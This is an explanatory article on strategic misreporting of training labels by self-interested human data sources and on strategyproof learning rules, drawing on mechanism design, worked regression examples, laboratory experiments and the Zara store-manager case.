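# Strategic misreporting of training data and strategyproof learning

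## Learning from data supplied by people who care about the result

Strategic misreporting of training data means giving a machine-learning system false examples in order to move the resulting model in one's own favour. Strategyproof learning is the study of learning procedures under which nobody can gain by misreporting. The subject lies between machine learning and mechanism design, the branch of economics that makes rules for people who hold private information and may lie about it. Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia (2010) gave the problem a general form in *Incentive compatible regression learning*, using a search engine as their introductory example.

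In their example, a search company hires people to score pairs of a query and a web page. It pools the scores and trains a ranking function on them to score the pairs that nobody has rated. For the query "Jaguar", most search engines put the car maker's site at the top. A rater who loves animals knows this and gives the site a far lower score than it deserves, hoping that pages about the big cat will rise. A car enthusiast may counter by scoring automotive sites far too high. The company then trains on scores that don't reflect what either rater believes. Ratings of this kind still matter commercially. In September 2025, a US court ordered Google to share data including quality raters' scores with competitors, according to PPC Land's *Google's RankEmbed system forced to share secrets in antitrust remedy*, a trade-press report on the ruling.

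The Jaguar raters are hypothetical, but Dekel and colleagues also gave a real example. The fashion chain Zara fed its store managers' stock requests into a regression model of demand. The managers' pay depended largely on sales in their own stores, and when they expected an item to run short, they often asked for more than they needed.

### Supervised learning in brief

In supervised learning, a computer uses examples that come with answers to produce a rule for answering new cases. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, illustrate this with a visitor to a Pacific island who wants to know which papayas in the market will taste good. The visitor tastes some, notes the colour and softness of each, and looks for a pattern. The answer attached to an example (tasty or not, or a relevance score for a web page) is its label. The task is regression when the labels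 are numbers and classification when they are categories.

The hypothesis class is the set of models the learner considers, such as all straight lines or all constants, and the learner fixes it before seeing any data. A loss function assigns a number to each error. Absolute loss is the distance between the prediction and the label. Squared loss is the square of that distance, so one error of 10 counts as much as a hundred errors of 1. Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the model in the class with the smallest average loss on the training data. For linear models and squared loss, this is least squares.

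A model generalises if it also does well on cases outside the training data, and a good fit alone doesn't ensure that. A rule that memorises every papaya the visitor has tasted and calls all others bad makes no errors on the training data, but in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's example it is wrong about half of all new papayas. The usual protection is to limit the hypothesis class. The guarantees that come with this normally assume independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) sampling, meaning that every example, past or future, comes from one fixed distribution and no example influences another. The textbook chapter *Foundations of Supervised Learning* describes this as a simplifying assumption and adds that many algorithms give useful results without it. The framework so far doesn't account for labels from someone with a stake in what the model learns.

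### The learning game

Dekel and colleagues add such people by turning learning into a game. Its players are sources: people or organisations that supply training data and care about the resulting model. Source i has in mind a function oᵢ, which gives the label it believes right for every input, and a distribution ρᵢ, which says how much it cares about each input. The animal lover's distribution puts heavy weight on wildlife queries. If the final model is f, the source's loss is the average error it sees in f, over the inputs it cares about and measured against the labels it believes:

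Rᵢ(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), oᵢ(x))], with x drawn from ρᵢ.

The designer draws some inputs from each source's distribution and asks that source to label them. The source can report its true labels or any others. The inputs are public, so it can lie only about labels. A learning rule then turns all the reports into one model from the hypothesis class. Each source knows the rule and chooses its report to minimize its own loss. The designer wants a low average of Rᵢ(f) over all sources.

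That last goal rests on a substantial assumption. The game has no correct answer apart from what the sources believe, and the animal lover's honest view of "Jaguar" counts as much as the car enthusiast's. The search company is assumed to have picked raters whose average opinion suits the average user. If it picked badly, or if the raters are sincerely mistaken, even honest reports will reproduce the fault.

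Other versions of the game differ in who can misreport and what they can misreport. Chen, Podimata and colleagues (2018), in *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions*, sort the research by the information a source can falsify, by what the source wants (an accurate prediction for itself, or privacy), and by whether the designer can pay. In a recent variant, *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (2026), a user chooses the whole dataset to report, considering how the learner will interpret it.

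Dekel and colleagues give two reasons for requiring honest reports, even though a good model might come out of dishonest ones. The first is that no learning guarantee is possible without honesty. Empirical risk minimisation works because average loss on a sample estimates average loss in general, and a sample with false labels does not provide that estimate. The second is that requiring honesty need not make the results worse. Suppose some rule gives excellent results in an equilibrium where sources lie, meaning that each lie is the best reply to the others. The designer could then build a new rule that takes the true labels, works out the lies the sources would have told, and feeds those to the old rule. The output is the same, and the sources no longer need to lie. Economists call this the revelation principle. It is hard to apply in practice because the designer has to know which lies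 to simulate, but it explains why researchers look for good rules among those that give sources no reason to lie.

### The smallest example

In an example from Dekel and colleagues, two sources supply one label each, and the model returns the same constant c for every input. Source A's true value is 2 and source B's is 0. Least squares picks the c that minimises (c − 2)² + (c − 0)². The derivative is zero when 2(c − 2) + 2c = 0, so c = 1, the mean. Each source has a loss of 1.

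If A falsely reports 4 while B still reports 0, the mean becomes 2, which is what A wanted. A's loss falls to 0, but B's rises from 1 to 4. The total squared error against the true values doubles from 2 to 4.

A can benefit from exaggerating without knowing B's exact report. Even reporting 3 would bring the model to 1.5 and cut A's loss to 0.25, and some upward exaggeration helps whenever B reports less than 2. With more sources, A has to exaggerate more to get the same effect, but still has a reason to do it. If A faces 99 sources that all report 0, the honest mean is 0.02, and A would have to report 200 to get a model of 2. A designer might notice a report of 200, but a report of 10 still moves the mean to 0.1, which is closer to 2. Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* that a median with suitable tie-breaking prevents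 this kind of manipulation, though it can increase squared error.

### Honest rules and useful rules

A learning rule is strategyproof if no source can lower its loss by misreporting, whatever the others report. When each source supplies one label, write f(t, y₋ᵢ) for the model that the rule returns if source i reports t and the others report y₋ᵢ. Strategyproofness then requires, for every source i with true label yᵢ, every alternative t and every y₋ᵢ,

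ℓ(f(yᵢ, y₋ᵢ)(xᵢ), yᵢ) ≤ ℓ(f(t, y₋ᵢ)(xᵢ), yᵢ).

This condition is demanding because it has to hold even when the other sources are lying. A source can therefore decide what to do without predicting how the others will behave. A single counterexample is enough to show that a method fails the condition, and least squares fails it on the values 2 and 0.

A rule is group-strategyproof if no coalition can misreport so that some member gains and none loses. Chen and colleagues give a rule that is strategyproof but not group-strategyproof. Two sources, A and B, each supply one point, and the rule swaps their labels, drawing the line through (x₁, y₂) and (x₂, y₁). Neither source can affect the prediction at its own input, so neither can gain by lying alone. Suppose again that A's true value is 2 and B's is 0. If both report honestly, the rule predicts 0 for A and 2 for B, and both predictions miss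 by 2. If A and B agree to report each other's values, both predictions are correct.

Definitions of group strategyproofness vary. In *Approximate Mechanism Design Without Money*, Procaccia and Tennenholtz rule out only joint lies that make every member of the group strictly better off. They reason that someone who gains nothing won't join a coalition whose members cannot pay one another. Some of their results hold only for this weaker version.

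It is easy to make a rule that gives no one a reason to lie if the rule doesn't also have to be accurate. A rule that always returns 0 is even group-strategyproof, because no lie can change its output. But it is useless. If every source has the true value 5, the rule misses all of them by 5, while the constant 5 would have fitted them perfectly.

The approximation ratio exists to exclude such rules. It is the largest value, over all possible true data, of the rule's error divided by the smallest error any model in the class could achieve. A ratio of 1 means the rule always finds the best model, and a ratio of 2 means its error is never more than double the minimum. The rule that always returns 0 has no finite ratio, because in the last example the minimum error is zero and the rule's error is not. Any rule with a finite ratio must return the exact model whenever one model fits all the true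 labels, so every model in the class must be the output for some set of reports.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Choosing one model on behalf of many sources looks a good deal like an election. The sources are the voters, the models are the candidates, and each source ranks the models by its own loss. Elections come with a famous obstacle, which Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, states it precisely. Take any scheme that selects a single alternative from ranked ballots without using chance. Then at least one of the following is true:

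- some voter, in some situation, can get a better result by misstating their ranking;
- the scheme is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always gets their favourite among the possible outcomes;
- the scheme has at most two possible outcomes.

If the theorem applied directly to learning, then with three or more models in the class, only dictatorships could be strategyproof and have a finite approximation ratio, because a finite ratio requires every model to be a possible output. Dictatorships can be very inaccurate. If the dictator among n sources has the true value 1 and everybody else has 0, the rule returns 1, for a total squared error of n − 1. The mean, which is the best constant, would have an error of (n − 1)/n, so the dictatorship's error is n times as large.

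Dekel and colleagues observe that the theorem does not apply directly, because it assumes that voters may hold any ranking. Sources that rank models by their loss cannot hold most rankings. For example, with one true value and constant models, no source can rank the constant 1 below both 0 and 2, because preferring 0 to 1 requires a true value under 0.5 and preferring 2 to 1 requires one over 1.5. Such preferences are single-peaked, meaning that there is one ideal outcome and, of two outcomes on the same side of it, the source never prefers the farther one. Much of the positive theory starts from this restriction. Even so, sources can still gain by lying when the learner computes the most accurate model, as the mean of 2 and 0 showed, so some other requirement usually has to be relaxed. Procaccia and Tennenholtz proposed keeping strategyproofness exact, accepting a less accurate outcome,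 and measuring the lost accuracy with the approximation ratio.

Randomisation is another way to make a rule strategyproof, though it helps little in elections. Gibbard showed in 1977 that a strategyproof voting scheme that uses chance must be a lottery over schemes in which either only one voter counts or only two fixed alternatives can win. One example is to adopt the first choice on a randomly drawn ballot. Gibbard considered such schemes unattractive. Randomisation is more useful in learning. Suppose the model is a constant and the rule, known as random dictator, returns the report of a source drawn at random. Returning source j's value adds n(yⱼ − mean)² to the minimum total squared error. Averaged over the draw, the extra error is the sum of (yⱼ − mean)² over all sources, which equals the minimum error. The expected error is therefore exactly twice the minimum, however many sources there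 are. Randomised rules also permit a looser standard, strategyproofness in expectation, under which no source can lower its expected loss by misreporting. Huang and colleagues stress that this standard depends on the exact form of the loss, since a source that especially dislikes large errors judges a gamble differently from one whose loss is simply the distance.

The designer may also be able to pay or charge sources so that they lose more by lying than they gain. Fotakis's lecture slides, *Mechanism Design without Money*, list another option, which is to use voting systems that are computationally hard to manipulate. This now looks less promising, because the prominent voting rules are usually easy to manipulate, as Procaccia reports in *Can Approximation Circumvent Gibbard-Satterthwaite?*. That paper instead studies randomised rules that approximate them.

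The remaining option is to accept approximate honesty. A rule is ε-strategyproof if no source can gain more than a small amount ε by misreporting. Dekel and colleagues need this weaker standard because the designer sees only a sample of the inputs each source cares about, and a rule that is exactly strategyproof on the sample is only approximately strategyproof on the source's whole distribution. The required number of labels grows with 1/ε², so halving the possible gain takes about four times as many labels. *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (2026) adopts a related standard for training spread over many participants with no central coordinator. It uses payments to limit each participant's expected gain from dishonesty to ε, which makes honesty by everyone an approximate equilibrium, but this limit is guaranteed only when the other participants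 are honest.

The argument for tolerating a small ε is that people won't bother to lie for so little gain. That seems fair for a rater paid by the hour, but it is less convincing for a company whose income depends on its place in the ranking, because ε is measured in prediction error, and a very small change in prediction error can be worth a lot of money.

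## What ordinary learning rules produce when sources misreport

In the smallest example, two sources competed to set a single constant. But most models make predictions for many inputs, and a false report about one input changes the predictions for the others.

### One false report moves the whole line

Three sources sit at x = 0, 1 and 2, with true values 0, 0 and 3, and the learner fits a straight line by least squares. If all three report honestly, the line is y = 1.5x − 0.5, which predicts 2.5 for the third source, 0.5 too low. If that source reports t while the other two report 0, the line becomes y = (t/2)x − t/6, and the prediction at x = 2 is 5t/6. The source therefore reports 3.6 and gets a prediction of 3, its true value.

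| Input x | True value | Prediction with honest reports | Prediction after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 4 | (no source) | 5.5 | 6.6 |

Both of the other sources get worse predictions, but the biggest change is at x = 4, where nobody supplied data. The lie moves the prediction there by 1.1, compared with 0.5 at the liar's own point. The lie tilts the line, so the shift keeps growing further out. The total squared error on the three true values is a poor indicator of this shift, since it rises only from 1.5 to 1.8.

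### When every source exaggerates

Other sources can answer a lie with lies of their own. In the earlier example, sources A and B have true values 2 and 0, and the model returns the mean of their reports. A reports 4 to bring the mean to 2. B can reply with −4, which brings it back to 0. A then needs to report 8, B needs −8, and so on. If reports have no limits, each source can always move the mean to its own true value, so the reports never settle as long as those values differ.

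In practice reports usually have limits, such as the top and bottom of a rating scale. Suppose every report must lie between 0 and 1 and the learner takes the mean. The true value is 0.2 for 70% of the sources and 0.9 for the other 30%, so the mean would be 0.41 if they all reported honestly. The low group wants a lower mean and reduces its reports until they reach 0, while the high group wants a higher one and raises its reports until they reach 1. The mean is then 0.30. Both groups would still like to move it toward their own true values, but neither can exaggerate any further, so the reports are in a Nash equilibrium.

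Both groups exaggerated as much as they could, but the low group has more members and had more room to exaggerate. Its reports fell by 0.2, while the high group's rose by only 0.1, so the result moved down by 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.11.

That gap stays the same however many sources there are, because the calculation uses only the two groups' shares. Sampling theory's assumption that errors tend to cancel doesn't hold here, so more data doesn't bring the average closer to the truth as it normally would.

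*Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation* (Renault and Trannoy, 2011) gives a general rule for large populations. The equilibrium is the number y* for which the share of sources with true values above y* equals y*. In the example, 30% of the sources have values above 0.30. If the honest mean is μ, the equilibrium must lie between 1 − √(1 − μ) and √μ, or between 0.23 and 0.64 for μ = 0.41. The paper puts the largest possible gap between the equilibrium and the honest mean at about 0.21, but that is the maximum for μ = 0.5, and its bounds allow a gap of 0.25 when μ = 0.25. For example, if half the sources have the value 0 and half have 0.5, the second group reports 1 and the mean becomes 0.5 instead of 0.25. Sources with moderate values can distort the result most, since they have the most room to exaggerate.

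Sources need little information to behave this way. In the 70–30 example, each one needs to know only whether the result will be above or below its own value. Renault and Trannoy cite their earlier finding that, in a large population, the equilibrium converges to the same value whether or not participants know each other's preferences.

Even when sources manipulate the mean, it can be closer to the honest mean than the median is. The median gives nobody a reason to lie, but in the 70–30 example it is 0.2, which is further from the honest mean than the manipulated mean of 0.30. Renault and Trannoy show that when the honest mean is between 1/4 and 3/4, the equilibrium mean's largest possible distance from it is smaller than the median's. The median is still sometimes closer. In one of their examples, the honest mean is 0.28, the median is about 0.33 and the equilibrium mean is 0.40.

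### Least squares and related rules

Hossain and Shah (2020), in *The Effect of Strategic Noise in Linear Regression*, extend this analysis from constants to linear models with any number of input variables. They consider every learning rule that chooses the coefficients β to minimise

Σᵢ |ỹᵢ − β·xᵢ|ᵖ + R(β), with p > 1,

where ỹᵢ is source i's report. R is a regulariser, a convex penalty that can be used to discourage large coefficients. With p = 2 and no penalty this is least squares, and with a squared penalty it is ridge regression. Hossain and Shah also count the lasso, another popular method, although their proofs assume a differentiable penalty and the lasso's has a kink at zero. Each source supplies one label between 0 and 1 and wants the prediction at its own input to be close to its true value. Some sources may be honest, and the learner doesn't know which.

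No rule in this class is strategyproof, because raising a source's report always raises the prediction for that source. A source whose prediction is too low can therefore gain by reporting a slightly higher value, unless its report is already at the limit. Absolute loss (p = 1) lies outside this class, and with suitable tie-breaking it gives a strategyproof line fit.

Hossain and Shah prove that an equilibrium always exists. In it, every strategic source either gets exactly its true value, reports 0 and still gets a prediction that is too high, or reports 1 and still gets a prediction that is too low. They also prove that all equilibria give the same model, even if the reports behind it differ. To see why, suppose two equilibria gave different models. Given these three cases, any strategic source with a higher prediction in the first equilibrium would report the same value or a lower one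 there. The reports and predictions would then move in opposite directions, which can't happen under a rule that fits its predictions to the reports.

In their third result, Hossain and Shah prove that a new rule that computes this equilibrium model from the true values is strategyproof. The revelation principle alone guarantees only that, under this rule, each source does best by reporting honestly when the others do.

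The 70–30 example with ten sources illustrates the argument. If nine sources play their equilibrium strategies, the remaining source, from the low group, can move the mean only between 0.30, by reporting 0, and 0.40, by reporting 1. Under the new rule, the source is asked for its true value, and the rule returns the point in that range closest to its answer. If its true value is 0.2, an honest answer produces 0.30. Answering 0.35 would produce 0.35, which is farther from 0.2, and no answer can produce a result below 0.30.

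For the mean, the new rule returns the median of the n true values together with the fixed numbers 0, 1/n, 2/n, …, 1. No similarly simple formula is known for regression in general. The result still weakens the case for keeping least squares when all sources are strategic, because if they reach equilibrium, some strategyproof rule would have given the same model without the lying.

### How much accuracy is lost

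Hossain and Shah measure the damage by the price of anarchy. This is the total squared error at equilibrium, measured against the true values, divided by the total squared error of least squares with honest reports, for the true values that make this ratio largest. For constant models without a penalty, the price of anarchy grows in proportion to the number of sources n, even if only one source is strategic and regardless of p.

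In their worst case with 100 sources and the mean, one source has the value 0.99 and the other 99 have the value 1. The first source reports 0 and gets a mean of exactly 0.99. This makes the total squared error 100 times the minimum, but no prediction is off by more than 0.01. The ratio is large because the honest fit was almost perfect. In the 70–30 example, where the groups really disagree, lying raises the squared error by only about 12%.

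For linear regression without a penalty, the price of anarchy has no upper limit. Hossain and Shah prove this with four sources at x = 0, 0.45, 0.55 and 1, whose true values are about 0, 0.455, 0.545 and 1. Least squares on honest reports fits these almost perfectly. In equilibrium, the two middle sources report 1 and 0, which flattens the line until it passes exactly through their true values. The outer two predictions are then off by about 0.054, and the total squared error is 101 times the honest minimum. If the middle sources are only 0.01 apart, and their true values change to match, the ratio passes 10,000, but the outer predictions are off by only 0.005. As the gap shrinks further, the ratio grows without limit while the errors approach zero. The theorem therefore rules out a general bound on the ratio, but it doesn't show that lying does great harm.

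Hossain and Shah also find an unlimited ratio for rules with a sufficiently heavy penalty, but this is little evidence about the effects of lying. In their proof, all the true values lie exactly on a model that the penalty would keep the rule from choosing even if everyone were honest. They leave open what happens with a light penalty.

They also ran simulations, which give a better idea of typical damage. On artificial data, the average ratio fell quickly as the number of sources grew, the opposite of the worst-case pattern for constants. One likely reason is that the artificial values were spread symmetrically around the true model, so upward and downward exaggerations mostly cancelled. The ratio rose with the number of input variables while there were fewer variables than sources. It also rose with p, and absolute loss did at least as well as the equilibrium of any rule with p > 1. Raising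 p doesn't always make things worse, though. In the 70–30 example, p = 3 gives an equilibrium of about 0.40, much closer to the honest mean than the 0.30 from p = 2.

For a more realistic test, Hossain and Shah took real Californian house prices, treated each as the true value of one source, and computed the equilibrium under least squares. The mean squared error rose by 27% when 10% of the sources were strategic and doubled when all of them were. The effect was milder on a second housing dataset, where least squares with a small share of strategic sources even beat absolute loss. The lying was simulated in both cases, with each source choosing the best possible reply to the others, so experiments are needed to find out how far real people behave like this.

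### Misreporting in the laboratory

*Strategic behavior in regressions* (Perote, Perote-Peña and Vorsatz, 2012) tested this with 96 students at the University of Valencia. The students played in fixed groups of eight for 48 rounds, and the experimenters presented the task as the design of an income tax. In each round, every student received a different income from 2, 4, 6, …, 16, which the others could see, and a private "contribution" equal to that income plus a random error with a standard deviation of 2. Students then reported a contribution between 0 and 24, and a computer fitted a line to the eight reports. A student earned 5 points minus the distance between the line's prediction and their true contribution, with a minimum of zero.

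The computer used least squares for half the groups and the resistant line, a strategyproof method based on medians, for the other half. The resistant line has as many points above it as below it, both among the three lowest incomes and among the three highest. Both halves received the same random errors, so the line-fitting method was the main difference between them.

| Average result | Least squares | Resistant line | Honest benchmark |
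|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between report and truth | 2.79 | 1.32 | 0 |
| Slope of the fitted line | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Intercept of the fitted line | 1.45 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Points earned per round | 2.91 | 3.26 | not reported |

Students misreported about twice as much under least squares, and the difference held at every income level. Their misreports didn't cancel out, and on average the fitted line predicted about 14.3 for an income of 16, where the true relationship gives 16, and about 3.1 for an income of 2. The limits on reports may explain why the line flattened. A student with a contribution near 16 could underreport by 16 but overreport by only 8, while one near 2 could overreport by 22 but underreport by only 2. As in the 70–30 example, the side with more room to exaggerate moves the result more.

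Least squares minimises the total squared error when reports are honest, and Perote and colleagues expected it to give higher earnings than the resistant line in that case, but it gave lower earnings with the reports the students actually made. The journal version, also called *Strategic behavior in regressions* (2014), confirms the overall pattern. It reports a serious bias under least squares, none detected under the resistant line, and earnings that were never lower under the resistant line.

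Students could gain nothing by lying under the strategyproof method, but their reports were still off by 1.32 on average, with little improvement over the 48 rounds. Some may not have noticed that lying couldn't help them. The least-squares figure also needs some care, because the instructions for those groups included a worked example in which a false report raised a participant's payoff from 0.7 to 3.9. The experiment therefore shows what people do once someone has explained that lying can raise their payoff, not how many would have worked that out alone.

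Experiments on group decisions that use the mean have had mixed results. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, found the predicted equilibrium behaviour when the best strategy was easy to identify. Marchese and Montefiori (2011), in *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, had participants choose the quantity of a public good by averaging their votes. According to Renault and Trannoy, that experiment found no strong misrepresentation, and its results fell between the honest mean and the equilibrium. Experienced or well-advised sources will probably reach the equilibrium, while casual participants will probably fall short of it.

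Renault and Trannoy also give an example from outside the laboratory, a French training tax. Firms had to pay the tax but could choose which schools and courses received it, so the overall split was a weighted mean of their choices. Most firms, especially small ones, gave everything to a single institution, as the equilibrium predicts. This behaviour may not be strategic, though, because a single payment also takes less paperwork.

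### Store managers at Zara

Researchers on strategyproof regression cite Zara most readily as a field example. The account comes from *Inventory Management of a Fast-Fashion Retail Network* by Caro and Gallien (2007), two operations researchers who helped the company redesign its stock distribution. Under the old process, each store manager received a weekly list of available items, without warehouse quantities, and requested an amount of each. Warehouse staff then adjusted the requests, usually downwards, to match the stock. Managers' pay depended on their own store's sales, so a manager who needed 30 coats and expected a cut had good reason to ask for 40, much as the third source on the line reported 3.6 to get 3.

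Caro and Gallien wrote that they "believe" managers frequently asked for more than they needed. They worked closely with the company, so their judgement carries some weight, but they gave no count of inflated requests or estimate of their size. Later authors have been less careful. Hossain and Shah cite a 2010 article by Caro and others as "substantial evidence" that the practice is widespread, and Huang and colleagues state the inflation as fact, citing the same article. But the passage Dekel and colleagues quote from that article also presents the inflation as a belief.

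The requests Caro and Gallien described went to warehouse staff at a time when no regression model used them. The new process combined managers' input with past sales to forecast demand, and an optimisation program then set the shipments. Managers still had a motive to inflate their requests, since the 2010 article only suggested that Zara might one day reward accurate forecasts. But past sales are harder to invent than requests, which should have left managers less room to distort the forecast. A field trial suggested that the new shipment program increased sales, but it didn't isolate the effect of inflated requests. The Zara case therefore provides a credible motive and an informed opinion that managers acted on it, but no measurement of how far false requests distorted a trained model.

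## How strategic reports differ from independent samples, random errors and attacks

Machine learning has standard ways of coping with imperfect data. Collecting more examples reduces sampling error, and testing a model on held-out data (labelled examples kept out of training) shows whether it has merely memorised its training set. Both methods assume that examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution (the i.i.d. assumption).

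### What independent sampling guarantees

Suppose a designer picks one model before seeing any data and then checks it on k independent examples, scoring each error between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a basic tool in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026), implies that the chance of the average error on the examples differing from the true error by ξ or more is at most 2·exp(−2kξ²). With 1,000 examples and ξ = 0.05, that chance is at most about 1.3%. With 4,000 examples, the same bound holds for ξ = 0.025.

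Training uses the data to choose the model, so the guarantee has to cover every model in the class at once. For a class of 1,000 models, the designer can bound the total chance of failure by adding up the chances for each model. Keeping that total at 1.3% widens the margin from 0.05 to about 0.077. Infinite classes need a different measure of size, the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. It is 3 for straight lines that split a plane into two categories.

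Zhang and Conitzer (2021), in *Incentive-Aware PAC Learning*, state the standard result for a class of models with VC dimension d. Given on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, empirical risk minimisation finds, with probability at least 1 − δ, a model whose true error is within ε of the best in the class. No other method can achieve this with substantially fewer examples.

### Why the guarantee fails for strategic reports

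The guarantee concerns the distribution that the labels come from, and strategic labels come from a different distribution than the true values. In the earlier 70–30 example, the true values average 0.41 but the equilibrium reports average 0.30. If the designer draws sources at random and they all play this equilibrium, the reports are still i.i.d. and Hoeffding's inequality applies. It then guarantees that the sample mean approaches 0.30, so collecting more data makes the designer more confident in an estimate that is about 0.11 too low.

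The distribution of reports also changes with the learning rule. Under the mean, 70% of the sources report 0 and 30% report 1. A designer who tests the median on these reports gets 0. But if the designer announced the median as the new rule, the sources would have no reason to lie, and the result would be 0.2. Ordinary theory compares all models and methods on one fixed distribution, so it cannot predict this change in the reports.

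Finally, sources respond to what they expect of each other, so their errors are correlated. Suppose 40 of 100 sources have the true value 0, another 40 have the value 1, and the remaining 20 have 0.5. The sources at 0 and 1 are already at the limits of the range and can't exaggerate. A source at 0.5 reports 1 if it expects the mean to be below 0.5, and 0 if it expects the mean to be above 0.5. If these 20 sources guess independently, their errors mostly cancel and the mean is typically off by about 0.02. If they all believe the same mistaken forecast, the mean is 0.4 or 0.6. With 10,000 sources in the same proportions, the typical error falls to 0.002 when they guess independently but is still 0.1 when they share a forecast.

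### Why held-out data do not reveal the problem

A designer who suspects overfitting compares the error on the training data with the error on held-out data. This comparison can't detect misreporting if the same sources labelled both parts in the same way. In the 70–30 example, the constant 0.30 has a mean squared error of 0.21 on the training reports and, with enough data, 0.21 on the held-out reports too. The test also ranks models wrongly:

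| Constant model | Error on held-out reports | Error on true values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (equilibrium) | 0.210 | 0.115 |
| 0.41 (honest mean) | 0.222 | 0.103 |

Diochnos uses "risk" for error measured against honest labels and "disagreement rate" for error measured against labels that may be faulty.

Labels from people with no stake in the model would expose the distortion. Labels from the original sources might also expose it, if the sources knew their labels would not be used to train models or choose between them. Later outcomes can also help. For example, a retailer can compare a demand forecast with its shops' later sales. But no later outcome can show which page is the best result for the search query "Jaguar", because the sources' opinions are the only standard.

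### Does lying stop paying in a large group?

Strategic misreporting by a single source seems to matter less when there are many sources. If n sources report values between 0 and 1 and the learner takes the mean, one source can move the result by at most 1/n. With 10,000 sources, that is 0.0001, so a source seems to have little reason to misreport. In *Threshold Strategy-Proofness*, Peters, Ehlers and Storcken (2004) prove that a voting rule that treats all voters alike limits the gain from misreporting in large groups exactly when each voter's influence falls to zero as the group grows. The mean meets this condition, even though it is not strategyproof.

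A source that can gain only a little by lying will be honest if lying costs it more than that gain. Suppose that moving the model by one full unit is worth V to a source and that telling any lie costs it c. With n sources, each can gain at most V/n, so honesty is its best choice once n exceeds V/c. A rater with V = $50 and c = $1 has no reason to lie among more than 50 sources. A company with V = $10 million can still gain up to $1,000 from a single report among 10,000. The value of c may reflect effort, the risk of getting caught or simple dislike of lying. *Efficient Nash Computation in Large Population Games with Bounded Influence* (2013) illustrates such private feelings with a staunch Democrat who finds it distasteful to vote for a Republican, even though one vote has almost no effect on the election.

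A penalty for exaggeration can limit bias even if it doesn't rule out every lie. If the penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, small lies still benefit the people who tell them, but the size of the most beneficial lie shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and so does the combined bias from all the lies.

But when a source loses nothing by lying, any gain is reason enough to lie. In the 70–30 example, the joint bias stays at 0.11 in a group of any size, because the number of liars grows as fast as each one's influence shrinks. The sources also can't easily agree to stop. Renault and Trannoy cite a proof that no group of sources can jointly change its equilibrium reports in a way that benefits all its members. The French training tax they discuss may be a real case of sources misreporting despite having little influence. It raised about €2 billion in 2011, so the small firms that gave everything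 to one institution could hardly affect the overall split.

The figure of 1/n also applies only when sources act separately and count equally. A company that controls 5% of the accounts can move the mean by 0.05, whether there are a hundred accounts or a million.

Sources with unusual inputs keep their influence too. Suppose 998 sources are at x = 0 and two are at x = 1, and the learner fits a line by least squares. The line passes through the average report at each input, so each of the two sources at x = 1 has half the weight in the prediction there. If their true values are 2 and 0, their situation is the same as in the smallest example, despite the 998 other sources. A search engine may have thousands of raters, but for a rare query the relevant n can be close to the number who rated that query.

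The objection therefore holds when the data come from many separate sources with modest stakes, similar inputs and some reluctance to lie. A large pool of casual raters may meet these conditions, but a few large data suppliers or an organised group do not.

### Noise, attacks and changes after deployment

Chen and colleagues place strategic noise between random noise and the errors an adversary introduces to sabotage a learner. They consider it often too pessimistic to treat sources as adversaries when they only want a better outcome for themselves, because they would supply clean data if given the right incentives. Three other problems resemble strategic misreporting but arise after training, when people react to the finished model.

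| Problem | Who acts | What changes | When | Why | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random label noise | Nobody | Labels | Data collection | Chance | More data |
| Malicious noise | An adversary, on randomly selected examples | Inputs and labels | Data collection | To defeat the learner | Robust methods, if the noise rate is low |
| Data poisoning | An attacker, on examples of its choice | Inputs, labels or the number of examples | Before training | To damage or subvert the model | Screening and robust methods |
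| Strategic misreporting | Sources | Usually labels | Before training | To get a model they prefer | Rules that reward honesty |
| Strategic classification | People the model judges | Their own features | After deployment | To get a better decision | Training that anticipates the change |
| Strategic withholding | People the model judges | Which features they reveal | After deployment | To get a better decision | Rules under which disclosure never hurts |
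| Performative prediction | Anyone affected by the predictions | Future data | After deployment | Any reason | Models that stay accurate after the reaction |

**Random label noise.** Random noise flips each yes-or-no label with a fixed probability η below 1/2, as when a tired annotator sometimes presses the wrong key. A model with true error r then disagrees with the labels at the rate η + (1 − 2η)r. If η is 0.2, models with true errors of 5% and 10% appear to have errors of 23% and 26%. The better model still looks better, so Diochnos concludes that empirical risk minimisation can cope with such noise. Strategic reports can reverse this ranking, as they did in the 70–30 example, where they made the worse constant look better.

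Under **malicious noise**, an adversary can, with probability η, replace both the input and the label of an example with anything it likes. Diochnos presents a theorem by Kearns and Li that no learner can guarantee a true error below ε if η is ε/(1 + ε) or more. For ε = 0.1, the limit on η is 1/11, or about 9%.

The proof uses two possible labelling rules that differ on only one input, v, which makes up 10% of genuine examples. When η is at the limit of 1/11, the adversary replaces 10 of every 110 examples on average. Of the 100 it leaves, an average of 10 show v with its correct label. The adversary makes all its replacements show v with the opposite label, so on average the learner sees each label for v equally often, whichever rule is correct. It can't tell which rule is correct, even with more data, and if it guesses wrong, it errs on 10% of genuine cases.

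Kearns and Li also had a more encouraging result, which *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) restates. An efficient method that needs m clean examples can be turned into one that withstands malicious noise at a rate on the order of ε or (log m)/m, whichever is smaller. If the adversary can change only labels, Diochnos shows that learning is possible at any noise rate below 1/2, provided that some model in the class fits the true labels perfectly. Strategic sources often control only labels too, but the share of false labels can be half or more, and in the 70–30 example every report is false.

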